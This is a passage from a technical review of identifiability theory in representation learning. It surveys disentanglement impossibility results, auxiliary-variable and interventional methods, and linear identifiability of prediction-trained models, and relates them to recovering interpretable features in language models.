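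These were small networks trained on simple pictures, using methods that are now at least seven years old. The results are a fair test of those methods, but they can't show that every later method must fail.

### Structure in real data

The theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary data, but real data are not arbitrary. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues stated this limit from the start, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) says that some models may naturally converge to the true z instead of a scrambled version. Such a preference among solutions that fit equally well is an inductive bias. It has to come with a matching assumption about the data, because the method succeeds only if the true factors are of the kind it prefers.

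Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, proposed a bias called local isometry: a small step of a given length in the space of factors changes the image by the same amount, whatever the starting point and direction. If two descriptions of the same images both have this property, the map between them preserves small distances, so it can only be a rotation or reflection combined with a shift. This excludes the scrambling map T for uniform factors, because T stretches some regions and squeezes others. Linear ICA can undo the remaining rotation if the factors are not normal. Horan and colleagues combined it with an older algorithm that exploits local isometry, and proved that the combination recovers the factors given unlimited data. The result also holds if the factors satisfy local isometry only after each is rescaled separately.

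They tested it on eight sets of realistic images from an image generator, each with two varying factors, such as the pose of a cat and the colour of its fur. On the cat images, the recovered coordinates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the true factors, against 0.39 for one of the comparison autoencoders. The method took seconds, while the autoencoders took over an hour.

This is a narrow exception to the pessimism of 2019. Each set contained 3,000 images for two factors, and sampling ten factors at the same density would require 3,000⁵ images, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. Local isometry is also a strong assumption. A white square moving on a black background satisfies it, but Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams's object of varying hue and width does not, whatever units one chooses.

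Gresele and colleagues suggested a weaker condition, in which different factors change the image in perpendicular directions but the size of the changes can vary. Formally, the columns of the Jacobian of f (the vectors ∂f/∂zᵢ) are orthogonal at every point. Hue and width nearly satisfy this, since hue changes the pixels inside the object and width changes those at its edge. Gresele and colleagues showed that the condition rules out many of the standard counterexamples, including those built with Darmois's trick, but did not prove that it makes factors identifiable in general.

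### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proves such a result without assuming that the factors are independent. Besides orthogonality and some technical smoothness conditions, the proof requires that every combination of factor values be possible, however rare. Altitude and temperature, for example, are correlated but meet this requirement, because a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm.

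Their example of a ball on a rectangular field shows what the second condition does. Length and width coordinates describe the ball's position, as do its distance and angle from a fixed point, and both descriptions satisfy orthogonality. Only length and width can take every combination of values, since the largest possible distance depends on the angle. But this result depends on the shape of the field. On the bend of a running track, distance from the centre of the bend and angle around it could take every combination instead, so the theorem would select those as the factors, even if the program that placed the ball had used length and width.

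Simon and colleagues trained 720 networks on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. Networks without the orthogonality constraint fitted the data just as well as the others but consistently failed to recover the factors, as expected from the 2019 theorem. Networks with the constraint often recovered the factors almost perfectly, whether or not the factors were independent.

The same idea helps to explain why VAEs disentangle. A standard encoder adds separate noise to each coordinate, and earlier work had shown that this pushes the decoder towards orthogonal directions. Simon and colleagues replaced the encoder's distribution with a more flexible one that removes this pressure but keeps the pressure towards independence. On 3DShapes, a set of computer-drawn scenes with known factors, the average score on one disentanglement metric fell from 0.53 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect. This is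 good evidence that the bias towards orthogonality caused much of the disentanglement. But *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) cites a 2021 result that this bias leads to disentanglement only when the pattern of variance in the dataset happens to match the factors.

The scores also show that the standard methods have solved little of the problem. The β-VAE's score of 0.53 on 3DShapes had a spread of 0.30 across ten seeds, so the result still depends heavily on the seed. On dSprites, the best of the three standard methods averaged 0.30, though this may be partly because orientation does not fit into a single continuous coordinate.

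Other recent papers differ on how much specialised methods are needed. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) reports that a plain autoencoder followed by linear ICA beat specialised disentanglement models most of the time on synthetic benchmarks, with almost no tuning. Horan and colleagues had tried much the same method on their realistic images and found it no better than a simple linear one, so its success probably depends on the data. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) proves identifiability for groups of coordinates rather than single ones, using properties of the mixing function and very weak assumptions about how the factors are distributed. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) accepts the 2019 theorem and builds in an explicit bias through rules for combining parts of the representations of different images.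 Attributes and objects need different rules, so the user has to decide in advance which kind of factor to look for.

These results refine the 2019 conclusion without overturning it. Unlabelled data can determine the factors if the mixing function meets certain conditions, and fairly general versions of those conditions are now known. But one can't confirm from the data that the true process meets them. If a representation satisfies the conditions of Simon and colleagues and fits the data, their theorem implies that no essentially different representation does both. The process that made the data could still have used factors that violate the conditions, as with the ball on the bend. Simon and colleagues avoid this problem by making orthogonality part of the definition of a meaningful factor, so the answer is unique partly because of that definition.

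Text seems unlikely to meet the conditions. A page can't be about poodles without being about dogs, so some combinations of properties are impossible. Words are also discrete, so it is unclear what it would mean for small changes in topic and in mood to alter a page in perpendicular directions.

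## Extra information that makes every factor recoverable

The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues applies to a learner with a single dataset and no restriction on how the factors produce it. Other theorems show that every factor can be recovered if the learner has more varied data or the factors have some special structure. How these requirements grow with the number of factors is important for recovering a complete list.

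### Auxiliary variables

Two independent standard normal factors, z₁ and z₂, stay independent after a rotation, so a learner cannot tell from one dataset which pair is the true one. Suppose a second dataset has the same mixing, but z₁ has variance 4 while z₂ still has variance 1. In that dataset, the rotated variables (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2 have covariance (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent and the learner can reject them.

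Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues built a general method on this idea, the identifiable VAE or iVAE, in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. With each observation x, the learner also sees an auxiliary variable u, such as a class label or the time of recording. The n factors must be independent of one another for any given u, and each must follow a distribution of the form

p(zᵢ | u) ∝ Qᵢ(zᵢ) exp(λᵢ₁(u)Tᵢ₁(zᵢ) + … + λᵢₖ(u)Tᵢₖ(zᵢ)),

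which statisticians call an exponential family. The k functions T are its statistics, and u affects the factor only through the weights λ. A normal distribution whose mean and variance both depend on u has two statistics, z and z². The mixing function can be any injective (one-to-one) function, but x must have at least n coordinates.

The proof compares log p(x | u) for different values of u. The mixing function contributes the same term for every u, so subtracting log p(x | u₀) from log p(x | u₁) removes it. Apart from a constant, what remains is a sum of the nk statistics, weighted by the differences λ(u₁) − λ(u₀). Any other model that fits the data must produce the same sum. Each further value of u gives another equation, and it takes nk equations to solve for nk statistics. The theorem therefore requires nk + 1 distinct values of u, including u₀. The differences in λ must also be linearly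 independent, so a further value of u doesn't help if its difference from u₀ in λ is a linear combination of the earlier differences.

Solving the equations recovers the statistics up to a linear transformation. In most cases a further argument rules out linear mixing, so each factor is recovered up to its position in the order and a function applied to it alone. The main exception is a set of normal factors for which u changes only the means. Two independent normal variables with unit variance remain independent when rotated, whatever their means, so the original factors can't be distinguished from rotated ones however many values u takes.

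For factors with two statistics each, the theorem requires 11 values of u if n = 5 and 20,001 if n = 10,000. With one statistic each, it requires 6 and 10,001. These numbers are sufficient, but the theorem doesn't establish whether fewer would also be enough.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on five simulated factors whose variances changed across 40 time segments of 1,000 samples each. They matched each learned coordinate to a true factor and averaged the correlations, a common score with a maximum of 1. iVAE scored above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover the factors. In the published paper, they also claimed that the theorem covers discrete observations, such as words, but they later found an error in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim. They did recover factors from simulated discrete data, so the result may still be true.

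### Interventions

Many properties are not independent even for a given u. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of sinks and mirrors, which often appear in the same photographs even though anyone can remove one and leave the other. Causal representation learning therefore looks for variables that can be changed separately and allows some of them to cause others.

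Each factor in such a model depends on its direct causes and some random noise. A perfect intervention removes a factor's dependence on its causes, though its value may still be random. An imperfect intervention changes how the factor depends on them (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023, *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*). If height affects weight, for example, a perfect intervention on weight would assign people weights at random, regardless of their height. Each intervention creates a new environment, which is a dataset with the same factors and mixing but a different distribution of the factors.

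Squires and colleagues studied linear mixing of factors that depend linearly on one another. They proved that baseline data and one perfect intervention on each factor determine all the factors up to order and scale. They also proved that, in the worst case, leaving out a single factor makes recovery impossible. In their two-factor example, z₁ = −z₂ + ε, where ε is noise independent of z₂, and the learner observes

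x₁ = −2z₁ + 2z₂, x₂ = 2z₁ − z₂.

Substituting for z₁ gives x₁ = −2ε + 4z₂ and x₂ = 2ε − 3z₂. The learner could therefore mistake the independent variables ε and z₂ for the factors. An intervention that changes the variance of z₂ would not reveal this mistake, but a perfect intervention on z₁ would. It makes z₁ independent of z₂, so the mistaken factor ε, which equals z₁ + z₂, becomes correlated with z₂. The learner would have to conclude that an intervention on one factor had created a new dependence, which is impossible under the model.

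Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, extended the result to any injective, differentiable mixing function. The factors must still depend linearly on one another, with normal noise. One perfect intervention per factor is again enough, and the learner does not need to know which factor changed in each environment. If the interventions are imperfect, the learner can recover only which factors are upstream of which others, even when the mixing is linear. The researchers also give a counterexample for arbitrary noise distributions.

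One environment per factor is necessary only if each intervention changes a single factor. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) proved in *Beyond identifiability* that about log n environments are enough for linear mixing if each intervention changes many factors at once. In their model, an intervention holds the chosen factors constant, so x varies only along the directions of the remaining factors. To find the direction of factor i, the learner looks for the only direction along which x varies in every environment that leaves i free. This works if every other factor is constant in at least one of these environments.

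For 10,000 factors, 16 such environments can be enough if each factor is held constant in a different set of eight. There are 12,870 such sets, and none contains another. The sets can also be chosen at random. If each environment held a random half of the factors constant, 80 environments would meet the condition with a probability of about 99%. The learner does not need to know which factors were held constant, but the theorem also requires baseline data at two noise levels. The number of examples needed still grows roughly in proportion to the number of factors left free, according to Lee, Jin and Aragam's error bound for the mixing matrix. It would also be hard to find even 16 natural situations that each hold thousands of factors constant.

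### Sparse effects and clusters

Another group of theorems restricts which observed variables each factor can affect. *Structural sparsity* requires that, for each factor, some group of observed variables shares that factor and no other. If one pixel depends on factors 1 and 2, and another on factors 1 and 3, the pair singles out factor 1. The condition is fragile because one factor that affects every observed variable breaks it. A lamp that lights the whole scene affects every pixel, so every group of pixels shares the lamp and no other factor can be singled out. The language of a web page would cause the same problem, since it affects every word. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) covers cases in which only some factors meet the condition, but it uses an auxiliary variable to separate the others.

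*Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) instead assumes that each action, or each factor's past value, affects only a few factors. A coordinate that blends two factors would respond to actions on either one, so training the model to use as few links as possible between actions and coordinates discourages such blends. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) shows that this training can separate the factors completely or only into groups, depending on the true pattern of links.

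*Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) gives a result that needs neither an auxiliary variable nor an intervention. It assumes that the factors come from a mixture of normal distributions, so the data form clusters, and that the mixing function is continuous, injective and piecewise affine. Piecewise affine means that the function is a linear map plus a shift within each of many regions, as in neural networks built from ReLU units. Under these assumptions, the data determine the factors and the mixing function up to an affine map. The proof works because a mixture of normal distributions is so smooth that its density in one small region determines its density everywhere.

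Removing the remaining linear blend requires that the factors be independent within each cluster and that there be two clusters between which every factor's variance changes by a different ratio. The clusters serve much the same purpose as the auxiliary variable in iVAE, but the learner never sees the cluster labels. In theory, two clusters are enough for any number of factors. However, if 10,000 ratios are evenly spaced between 1/10 and 10 on a logarithmic scale, neighbouring ratios differ by about 0.05%. Measuring one ratio that precisely would take about 20 million examples from each cluster, even if the learner already knew the factor and the cluster labels.

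Kivva and colleagues show that the result fails if either the mixing function or the distribution of the factors can be arbitrary. They also caution that the common use of ReLU networks does not mean the process behind real data is piecewise affine.

### How the requirements grow

| Result | Mixing function | What remains undetermined | Extra data for 5 factors | Extra data for 10,000 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
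| Khemakhem and colleagues, two statistics per factor | injective | order, and a function of each factor | 11 values of u | 20,001 values of u |
| Squires and colleagues | linear, injective | order and scale | 5 interventions and a baseline | 10,000 interventions and a baseline |
| Buchholz and colleagues | injective, differentiable | order and scale | 5 interventions and a baseline | 10,000 interventions and a baseline |
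| Lee, Jin and Aragam | linear, injective | order and scale | 4 joint interventions and two baselines | 16 joint interventions and two baselines |
| Kivva and colleagues, strongest version for the factors | piecewise affine, nearly injective | order, scale and shift | 2 suitable clusters | 2 suitable clusters |

The first three results require a number of datasets or values of u that grows in proportion to the number of factors. The other two need far fewer, but each factor must still differ from every other factor, either in which environments hold it constant or in its ratio of variances. If two factors always change together, none of these methods can separate them.

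All five results also assume that there are no more factors than observed coordinates. This is reasonable for images, which have thousands of pixels, but in superposition the factors outnumber the coordinates. Some theorems cover that case if the mixing is linear. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) gives an exact condition for the data to determine the mixing matrix when the factors are independent. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) shows that one perfect intervention per factor is still enough to determine the mixing and the causal links, provided that the factors are not normally distributed.

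*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that even when the mixing matrix is known, the factors cannot always be recovered. If a microphone records the sum of two voices and the reading is 5, the voices could be contributing 2 and 3, or 1 and 4. Knowing that the microphone picks up both equally well does not help. Recovering the voices takes a further assumption, such as that only one person speaks at a time.

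### When the number of factors is unknown

Users of iVAE have to choose the number of coordinates without knowing the right number for a new dataset. Some theorems provide it. In the linear setting of Squires and colleagues, the number of factors is the rank of a matrix computed from the data, or the number of independent directions in which x varies. The learner can also work out which environments changed the same factor, and so notice if a factor has no intervention. For nonlinear mixing, Buchholz and colleagues proved that any two models that fit the data have the same number of factors, but only if the interventions cover every factor in both models.

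Discrete factors are harder to count because several can always be merged into one. Kivva and colleagues need extra conditions to recover the number of discrete variables behind their clusters. One of these conditions selects the description with the most variables, so the number they recover depends partly on a convention.

Khemakhem and colleagues tried to estimate the number of factors from how well the model fits. They simulated 80 observed variables from 15 factors and trained models with between 2 and 40 coordinates. The fit (a lower bound on the log-likelihood) improved as they added coordinates, with a visible bend at around 15. This is encouraging for clean simulated data, but a corpus with a long tail of rare factors might have no clear bend, since each extra coordinate would improve the fit only slightly.

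The experiment did not measure how accurately a model recovers the factors when it has the wrong number of coordinates, and the main theorems do not cover this case. If there are too few coordinates, no setting of the model reproduces the data exactly, so a proof that compares two perfectly fitting models does not apply. If there are too many, some may have no effect on the data, just as y has no effect on the output of f(x, y) = x, an example from Kivva and colleagues. Such a coordinate is harmless if the learner recognises it, but the theorems do not guarantee that the others will each follow one factor.

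Work on wrong assumptions has mostly dealt with other errors. In *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied observations that remain dependent on one another even when the factors are known, contrary to the usual assumption. They proved that the factors can still be recovered exactly if the violations are small and further conditions, including sparsity, hold. Otherwise, the learner can approximately recover the space the factors span, but not the individual factors.

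### Simulated and real tests

The largest of these image experiments had 20 factors. Buchholz and colleagues generated images of ten balls, each with two coordinates, and used one intervention per coordinate. The learned factors had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true coordinates, compared with 0.22 for an ordinary VAE. With five balls, their method averaged 0.94. The ten-ball test used 500,000 baseline images and 25,000 from each of the 20 interventions, a million in all. The researchers also gave the model the correct number of factors.

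More recent tests have used fewer factors. The 2026 experiments by Simon and colleagues used at most nine, all simulated. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) used only five but tested the methods on a physical device. In this "light tunnel", a lamp with adjustable red, green and blue levels shines through two rotating polarisers onto a camera. The factors are the three colour levels and the two polariser angles, and the observations are the photographs. A network trained with labels could predict all five factors from the photographs, so the photographs contained the necessary information.

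Gamella and colleagues tested the method of Buchholz and colleagues on 60,000 photographs, 10,000 from each of six environments. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.285 with the true settings. The correlation rose to 0.891 on images from a noiseless simulator. The most likely explanation is noise from the flickering lamp and the camera, which the implementation does not allow for. The theory can accommodate noise that is simply added to the image, but the strength of the noise in the tunnel depends on the polarisers.

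Two other kinds of method also failed. One looks for the factors that two types of measurement share. It recovered the three colour levels as a group from photographs and light sensors, but could not recover either polariser's angle from photographs and an angle sensor. The sensor's readings alone were almost perfectly correlated with the angle. The other method, CITRIS, uses sequences of images with labels showing which factor changed at each step. On average, its coordinates explained only 9% of the variance in the factors they were supposed to match, and 12% in the simulation.

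These results are strong evidence that the theorems do not yet lead to reliable methods, since data such as web pages are surely harder to analyse than a lamp and two polarisers. They don't refute the theorems, which assume unlimited data and perfect training. The experiment also tested only the assumptions about mixing, because the experimenters chose the distribution of the settings.

Too little data can be a problem even when the assumptions hold. Squires and colleagues fitted a model to gene activity in lung cancer cells, using ten mutations as interventions. Their method then recovered that model from simulated data, but they used between one million and 100 million samples, while the original dataset had 90,000 cells.

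### Environments in ordinary data

One objection to applying these results to language is that a web corpus is not divided into labelled environments, and nobody can intervene on the process that produced it. The usual reply is that natural variation can replace experiments. Pages come from different sites, authors and years, and there are more than enough websites to supply 20,001 values of u.

Khemakhem and colleagues used natural variation in this way with brain scans of one man from 84 successive days, treating each day as a value of u. The data covered six brain regions, and six factors with two statistics each would need only 13 values of u. The true factors were unknown, so they could only check the causal links they inferred against anatomy. Two of these links were anatomically impossible as direct connections, but both could be indirect effects.

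Theory also offers some support. The overview *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) concludes that changes across environments can identify the factors if the model limits what may change. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that the whole pattern of causal links can be recovered without interventions on single factors, but each coordinate may still mix a factor with some of its direct causes. For example, if height affects weight, the coordinate for weight may include some height, so we could not tell from the data whether it represents weight or weight adjusted for height.

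Enough websites are therefore easy to find, but they must also differ in enough independent ways, and the mixing must be the same for all of them. A medical journal and a patients' forum may describe the same illness in different words, which looks like a change in the mixing. One could treat writing style as another factor, but in most of the theorems adding a factor increases the number of environments required.

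People can also create environments by selecting pages with a particular property, as Rajendran and colleagues do for their chosen concepts (their theorem needs only n + 2 datasets for n concepts). But like a linear probe, this works only for properties someone has already thought of. Natural environments avoid that problem, but they contain little information about rare factors. A property that occurs on one page in a million will usually be absent from a site with 100,000 pages, so we can't tell whether it is more common there than elsewhere.

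## What identifiability theory says about models trained by prediction

Methods such as iVAE are designed to recover factors, but most large models are trained for other tasks. Classifiers learn to predict labels, and language models the next token. Each label or next token carries extra information about the input, much like the auxiliary variable in iVAE, so ordinary training might recover the factors as a by-product. According to several theorems, it does under certain assumptions, though mostly only up to a linear map.

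### Two models with the same predictions

At its last layer, a language model turns a text x into a representation f(x) with M coordinates. It also stores a vector g(y) for every token y, and it predicts the next token with the softmax formula

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models always give the same probabilities, the representation in one is a linear function of the representation in the other. Dividing the probability of token a by that of token b cancels the sum, and taking logarithms gives

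log p(a | x) − log p(b | x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).

If a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities, the left side is the same for both, so

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x).

For M pairs of tokens (a, b), let L be the matrix whose columns are the differences g(a) − g(b), and let L′ be the corresponding matrix for the second model. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = Af(x) with A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ. A is the same for every text x because L and L′ depend only on the tokens.

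The matrices can be invertible only if there are at least M + 1 tokens. The smallest version of GPT-2 easily meets this condition, with 768 coordinates and about 50,000 tokens. The theorem also covers image classifiers, with labels in place of tokens.

A linear map can still mix features. Suppose one model has a coordinate s for how French a text is and a coordinate t for how formal it is. Another model could store s + t and s − t instead, and replace each token vector (g₁, g₂) with ((g₁ + g₂)/2, (g₁ − g₂)/2). Every product f(x)·g(y) stays the same, so every prediction does too. The theorem also only compares the two models with each other, so it doesn't show that either representation is a linear function of the true factors.

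*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to models with different numbers of coordinates and dropped the requirement that L and L′ be invertible. If the token vectors differ from one another in only two of three coordinates, the third coordinate of f(x) never affects a prediction and can be any function of the text. The theorem therefore applies only to the part of each representation that affects predictions. When two models make the same predictions, these parts are linear functions of each other, but the rest can differ in any way.

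The affected part has the same number of dimensions in all models that make the same predictions. Marconato and colleagues call this number the effective complexity. It can be smaller than the number of factors, because it can't exceed the number of coordinates in the smallest of these models, and superposition allows a model to represent more features than it has coordinates.

Suppose that a linear probe on a text's representation can predict how the model would answer "Is the text written in English?" if someone appended that question. If the relevant directions lie within the part of the representation that affects predictions, the theorem of Marconato and colleagues implies that such a probe exists either for all models with the same predictions or for none of them. The theorem guarantees less about other regularities. If the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from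 "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, it guarantees only that the steps in another model with the same predictions are parallel within the part that affects predictions. Researchers nevertheless often see parallel steps in whole representations. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the architecture or the training algorithm may make some of the equivalent models more likely than others.

### From predictions to factors

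Connecting a representation to the true factors requires assumptions about how the data arose. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, studied networks that learn from pairs of related observations, such as two altered copies of one photograph. For a pair x and x̃ and a set of unrelated images xᵢ, training minimises the average of

−log [exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) / (exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) + Σ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ)/τ))],

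where τ is a constant. This pulls the representations of related images together and pushes those of unrelated images apart.

The main theorem treats the factors of an image as a point z on a sphere, with all points equally likely. The factors z̃ of the related image have a density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), so they are likely to be close to z. The mixing from factors to images can be any injective function. As the number of unrelated images grows, the loss approaches, apart from constants, the cross-entropy between this true distribution of related images and the one the network implies. The cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions match, which requires f(x)·f(x̃) to be a fixed multiple of z·z̃ for every pair. A map between spheres that preserves dot products up to a fixed multiple can only rotate, reflect and rescale, so the representation equals the factors up to those changes.

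This does not contradict the 2019 impossibility theorem, because the pairs show which images have similar factors, and most scrambled descriptions would change those similarities. Another theorem covers factors that fill a box or another convex region. These factors are generally recoverable up to a linear map and a shift. For some distributions of pairs, only their order and signs remain unknown, which would be full recovery of the individual factors, but the loss has to use the same measure of distance as the true distribution of pairs.

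The assumption about pairs is hard to meet. The density exp(κ z·z̃) depends only on the distance between z and z̃, so all factors must vary about equally between related images. Researchers usually make the pairs by cropping and recolouring a photograph, which changes the colours a lot but doesn't change the species of an animal in it. However, Zimmermann and colleagues report experiments in which the representation stayed close to a linear function of the factors even when the actual distribution differed severely from the assumed one.

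Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved a similar result for ordinary classification. The factors again lie on a sphere, and each class c has a vector v꜀ around which its images cluster, with density proportional to exp(κ v꜀·z). If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability of class c as

exp(κ v꜀·z) / Σ exp(κ v꜀′·z).

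This is the softmax formula with z as the representation. A classifier with the lowest possible loss gives the same probabilities, so we can repeat the argument of Roeder and colleagues with the true process in place of the second model and conclude that f(x) is a linear function of z. The labels need not mean anything to people. Reizinger and colleagues prove the same result for a method that gives every training image its own label and trains the network to recognise altered copies of that image.

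The theorem requires at least d + 1 classes for d coordinates of z, and the class vectors must differ in every direction, which means the labels must depend on all the factors. In simulations with 100 classes, a linear function of the representation explained 99.8% of the variance in the factors for d = 5, 97.2% for d = 10 and 82.1% for d = 20. The figure for d = 5 fell to 65.5% when the images were packed more tightly around the class vectors.

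Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to classify the shapes in dSprites. Although these networks had to learn only shape, a linear function of one network's representation could predict size with a correlation of 0.92 and each position coordinate with a correlation of 0.99. Raw pixels already gave 0.92 for position. The theorem cannot explain these results, because it requires at least four classes for three factors and dSprites has only three shapes. Something else about the network or the images must have preserved the information. For ImageNet photographs, the researchers could test only properties that annotators had labelled, and some of these, such as brightness, could also be predicted from an untrained network.

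### Discrete concepts in text

Continuous factors on a sphere are a poor description of text. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, instead assume that a text and its next token come from discrete concepts, which may depend on one another in any way. Let c₁, c₂, … be all the possible combinations of concept values. Their theorem says that the last-layer representation of an ideal next-token predictor is approximately

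f(x) ≈ A[log p(c₁ | x), log p(c₂ | x), …] + b,

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. Besides the condition on token vectors, the approximation requires that the text and next token almost determine the concepts, and that certain individual tokens reveal little about them. Liu and colleagues also state an exact version for text that fully determines the concepts, but the combinations it rules out then have probability zero, which has no logarithm.

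The formula implies that if two texts differ in a single yes-or-no concept, their representations differ along a direction specific to that concept. This could explain why linear probes work, and why adding a direction to a representation can change a model's output.

This guarantee is much weaker than one that the representation is a linear function of the factors. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. If the representation has 4,096 coordinates, A maps a million numbers to 4,096, so it has no inverse. Recovering the concepts would require knowing a lot about which combinations are likely. Liu and colleagues leave unmixing individual concepts to future work.

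Researchers tested the theory on Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models with 27 yes-or-no concepts. For each concept, they computed a direction from differences between representations and trained a linear classifier. As predicted, each classifier lined up with the direction for its own concept and much less with the other 26. This result supports the theory only weakly, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

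### Nearly equal predictions

All these theorems apply to models that predict perfectly, or to pairs of models whose predictions are identical. Marconato and colleagues give two reasons why real language models don't predict perfectly. A fixed number of coordinates limits which probabilities a model can produce, and softmax gives every sequence of tokens a positive probability, even sequences that never occur.

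Two models can make nearly equal predictions without having nearly equivalent representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* for predictions that are close in the sense of a small KL divergence between the models' probabilities. In their construction, the first model is a classifier whose label vectors all have length ρ. Its representation of each input is closer in direction to the correct label's vector than to any other label's. The second model assigns the same vectors to different labels and moves the representations accordingly. As ρ grows, both models give each input's correct label a probability approaching 1. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 at ρ = 3 to 0.0001 at ρ = 18, but the average correlation between the representations, after the best linear matching, never rose above 0.001.

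The linear map between two models' representations depends on the ratios between all the probabilities the models assign, including tiny ones. Suppose two models both assign a probability of 99.99% to "cat" for a picture. One may give "dog" a thousand times the probability of "chair", and the other the reverse. The KL divergence between the models is still small, because "dog" and "chair" both have small probabilities, but the logarithms of the dog-to-chair ratios are very different.

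Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined a stricter distance, based on how much the differences in log probability vary across inputs and labels. If two models are within ε of each other on this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of coordinates and a dissimilarity of 0 means a match. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 coordinates, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/1,536. The researchers think a tighter bound is possible.

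They also trained the same image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, using two-dimensional representations. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation between the representations after linear matching was 0.55. In one model the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other between the cars and the horses. The KL divergence was about 1.1, so the models' predictions were not nearly identical. Two models can therefore perform equally well while disagreeing about individual images and organising them differently.

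### Sparse coding as the missing step

Even for a model that predicts perfectly, the theorems of Zimmermann and colleagues and of Reizinger and colleagues assume that the representation has as many coordinates as there are factors. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) proposes three steps for getting from such results to individual features.

The first step is to argue from the theorem of Reizinger and colleagues that the representation is a linear function of the factors, y = Φz. Klindt and colleagues illustrate this with images of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The representation of the image with both was close to the sum of the other two representations. This match was statistically significant across ten examples. Adding the pixels of the images gave no such match.

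The second step separates the factors by sparse coding. Given many representations y, a program looks for a list of directions Θ and, for each y, a vector ẑ of strengths that make

‖y − Θẑ‖² + λ‖ẑ‖₁

as small as possible. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second (the sum of the absolute strengths) penalises the use of many directions at once. If z has few active entries, this can work even when the factors outnumber the coordinates, and Shi and colleagues note that it can require far fewer coordinates than a linear readout. Sparse autoencoders are a fast approximation to this procedure.

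The third step checks the result. The true factors are unknown, so Klindt and colleagues assume that people can understand them more easily than mixtures of them. One test shows people words that activate the same feature, plus an intruder, as in "one, two, three, elephant". In a 2012 study that they cite, sparse coding raised people's precision on such a task from 46% to 92%. But the intruder can be ambiguous. In "apple, orange, android", it could be "android" if the feature is fruit, or "orange" if the feature is operating systems. The assumption also presupposes the fifth premise of the argument for full recovery, since a factor that nobody can understand would look like a failure of the method.

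Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the steps do not yet fit together. The theorem in the first step assumes equal numbers of factors and coordinates, but the second step is needed mainly because there are more factors than coordinates. The theorem also places the factors on a sphere, where all coordinates are typically nonzero, while sparse coding needs most of them to be zero. The proposal is therefore a plausible research plan, but no proof covers the whole route from data to factors.

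### Convergence between models

If training tends to recover the same factors, different models should end up with similar representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as models improve, even image models and text models converge on a shared statistical model of reality. To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers took captioned pictures and checked whether the pictures closest to a given picture in the vision model were also the ones whose captions were closest to its caption in the language model. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest scores were about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers left open whether that counts as a strong match.

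Measurements of linear similarity also support this. Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 and found that their representations became more similar with more data, longer training and wider layers, from 64 to 8,192 units. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were much more similar across models than three earlier layers. We would expect this if the softmax argument explains the similarity, because it applies only to the last layer. In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks trained on a simple classification task had more similar representations, and that the similarity varied less between training runs. However, their CIFAR-10 example shows that two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same images, may not converge on similar representations.

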